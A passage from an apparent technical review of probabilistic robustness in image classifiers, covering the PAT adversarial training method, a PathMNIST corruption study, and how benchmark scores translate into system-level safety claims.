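The *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* paper of September 2026 introduces another method, PAT, and tests AT-PR a second time. Zhang and colleagues start from a random image and take 100 small steps that reduce its distance from x while raising the model's loss. The distance term keeps the search from moving far from x, so PAT uses no fixed radius. During training, they weight each resulting example by e^(−0.001 × loss), which is meant to stop extreme examples from dominating.

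They tested two network types on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100 random perturbations per image. PAT had the highest probabilistic score in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and radius. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The published scores must leave out images that the network misclassified before any perturbation, since 95% is higher than the networks' clean accuracy. The last two columns therefore again show scores multiplied by that accuracy. CLP trains on the clean image and penalises any difference between the network's outputs for that image and for an adversarial copy.

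| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under PGD attack | Published, 0.10 | Published, 0.20 | All images, 0.10 | All images, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% | 78.1% | 63.2% |
| CLP | 83.23% | 44.11% | 95.37% | 78.77% | 79.4% | 65.6% |
| AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% | 76.5% | 62.8% |
| PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% | 78.8% | 66.5% |

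When all images are counted, PAT still leads at radius 0.20 for both networks and both datasets, but CLP beats it at 0.10 in all four cases. PAT also scores 13 points lower than PGD under attack, in exchange for a modest gain under strong noise. Training it is slow, taking about 7 minutes per epoch on CIFAR-10, or nearly 12 hours in total.

These results support PRBench's conclusion that ordinary adversarial training already achieves most of what specialised methods can, at least under strong noise. They also show that the two measures can move in opposite directions when a method is designed for one of them. AT-PR was less accurate than PGD on clean images here, so its accuracy advantage did not reappear.

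The theory behind PAT explains less than the paper suggests. It includes a lower bound on probabilistic robustness under Gaussian noise, but at the chosen settings that noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 before truncation, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A bound for noise that strong has little relevance to perturbation radii of 0.10 to 0.20.

The weights are also too similar to have much effect, because an example with a loss of 10 gets a weight only 1% lower than one with a loss of zero. The paper credits the weights with raising one CIFAR-100 score from 63.98% to 67.12%, but variation between training runs seems a more likely cause. In another test, adding the same kind of weight to training with a single-step attack raised one network's accuracy under a PGD attack from 0% to 42.63%, while three other networks stayed at or near zero. Results this erratic should be checked with repeated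 runs.

Comparing absolute scores between the two papers is risky too. Both tested a ResNet-18 with standard training on CIFAR-10 at a nominal radius of 0.10, but they reported scores of 61.65% and 49.82%. The papers used different training settings and possibly different noise.

### Disturbances in medical images

The PathMNIST study of July 2026 applied PRBench's scoring method to disturbances that a laboratory might encounter. Zhang and colleagues used a dataset of 107,180 tissue images, 7,180 of them for testing, and six kinds of corruption. They compared two networks and did not try robust training.

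Motion blur was by far the most damaging, with scores near 40%. The other readings depended heavily on the disturbance:

| Disturbance | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Increased brightness | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Reduced brightness | 76.83% | 77.03% |

Pixelation and changes in staining or colour saturation did less harm. The more accurate ResNet-50 was clearly better under defocus and increased brightness but had almost no advantage under the other changes. This agrees with PRBench's finding that clean accuracy is a poor guide to stability under noise. The study included no adversarially trained network, so we can't tell from it whether adversarial training would have helped.

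If the scores leave out images the model misclassified before the perturbation, as PRBench's do, the results for all images are worse than the scores. The ResNet-18 would classify about 36% of the test images correctly both before and after motion blur. The next step for a laboratory would be to find out how often and how badly its own images are blurred.

### From a score to a safety claim

A benchmark score gives every test image equal weight and treats every perturbation as equally relevant to the user. A safety claim needs to weight inputs by how often they occur in use, a distribution that reliability engineers call the operational profile. Suppose a vehicle's classifier fails on 0.1% of images by day, 1% at dusk and 10% at night. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the failure rate is 3.7%. If the vehicle does 90% of its driving by day, 8% at dusk and 2% at night, the failure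 rate in use is 0.37%, a tenth of the test result. A fleet that drives mostly at night would have a rate well above the test result.

The noise needs the same justification. Zhao argues that the perturbation distribution should reflect the operational profile and that the radius should come from the system's specification. An error should also count only if it corresponds to a failure of the system. Mistaking a van for a lorry may be harmless, while missing a pedestrian is not, but both count equally in every score above.

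Someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable and what unit to measure it in. For a system that acts on request, such as an emergency shutdown, the usual unit is failures per demand. For one that runs continuously, it is failures per hour. A classifier that processes ten images a second classifies 36,000 an hour, so a failure rate of 0.37% per image means about 133 wrong answers an hour. Zhao points to standards such as IEC 61508, for the functional safety of electronic systems, and to the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

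Whether 133 wrong answers an hour are dangerous depends on the rest of the system. Suppose the vehicle misjudges an object only if three images in a row are wrong. All three images come from the same time of day, so day and night need separate calculations. At night the probability of three errors is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, and night driving makes up 2% of the total, so the overall rate is at least 2 in 100,000. That is about 400 times higher than the 5 in 100 million given by cubing the average rate of 0.37%. The rate is higher still if a dirty lens spoils all three images at once. The assessor therefore needs the failure rate under each condition and some evidence about which errors occur together.

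The overall rate must also reflect the uncertainty in the separate rates. If the 95% interval for the night-time rate runs from 5% to 15%, the overall rate per image could range from 0.27% to 0.47%, even if the other two rates are known exactly. More daytime tests would not narrow that range. Zhao says that combining such uncertainties in a full reliability model is an open problem, and that complete case studies, from the classifier's score to a claim about the whole system, are still needed.
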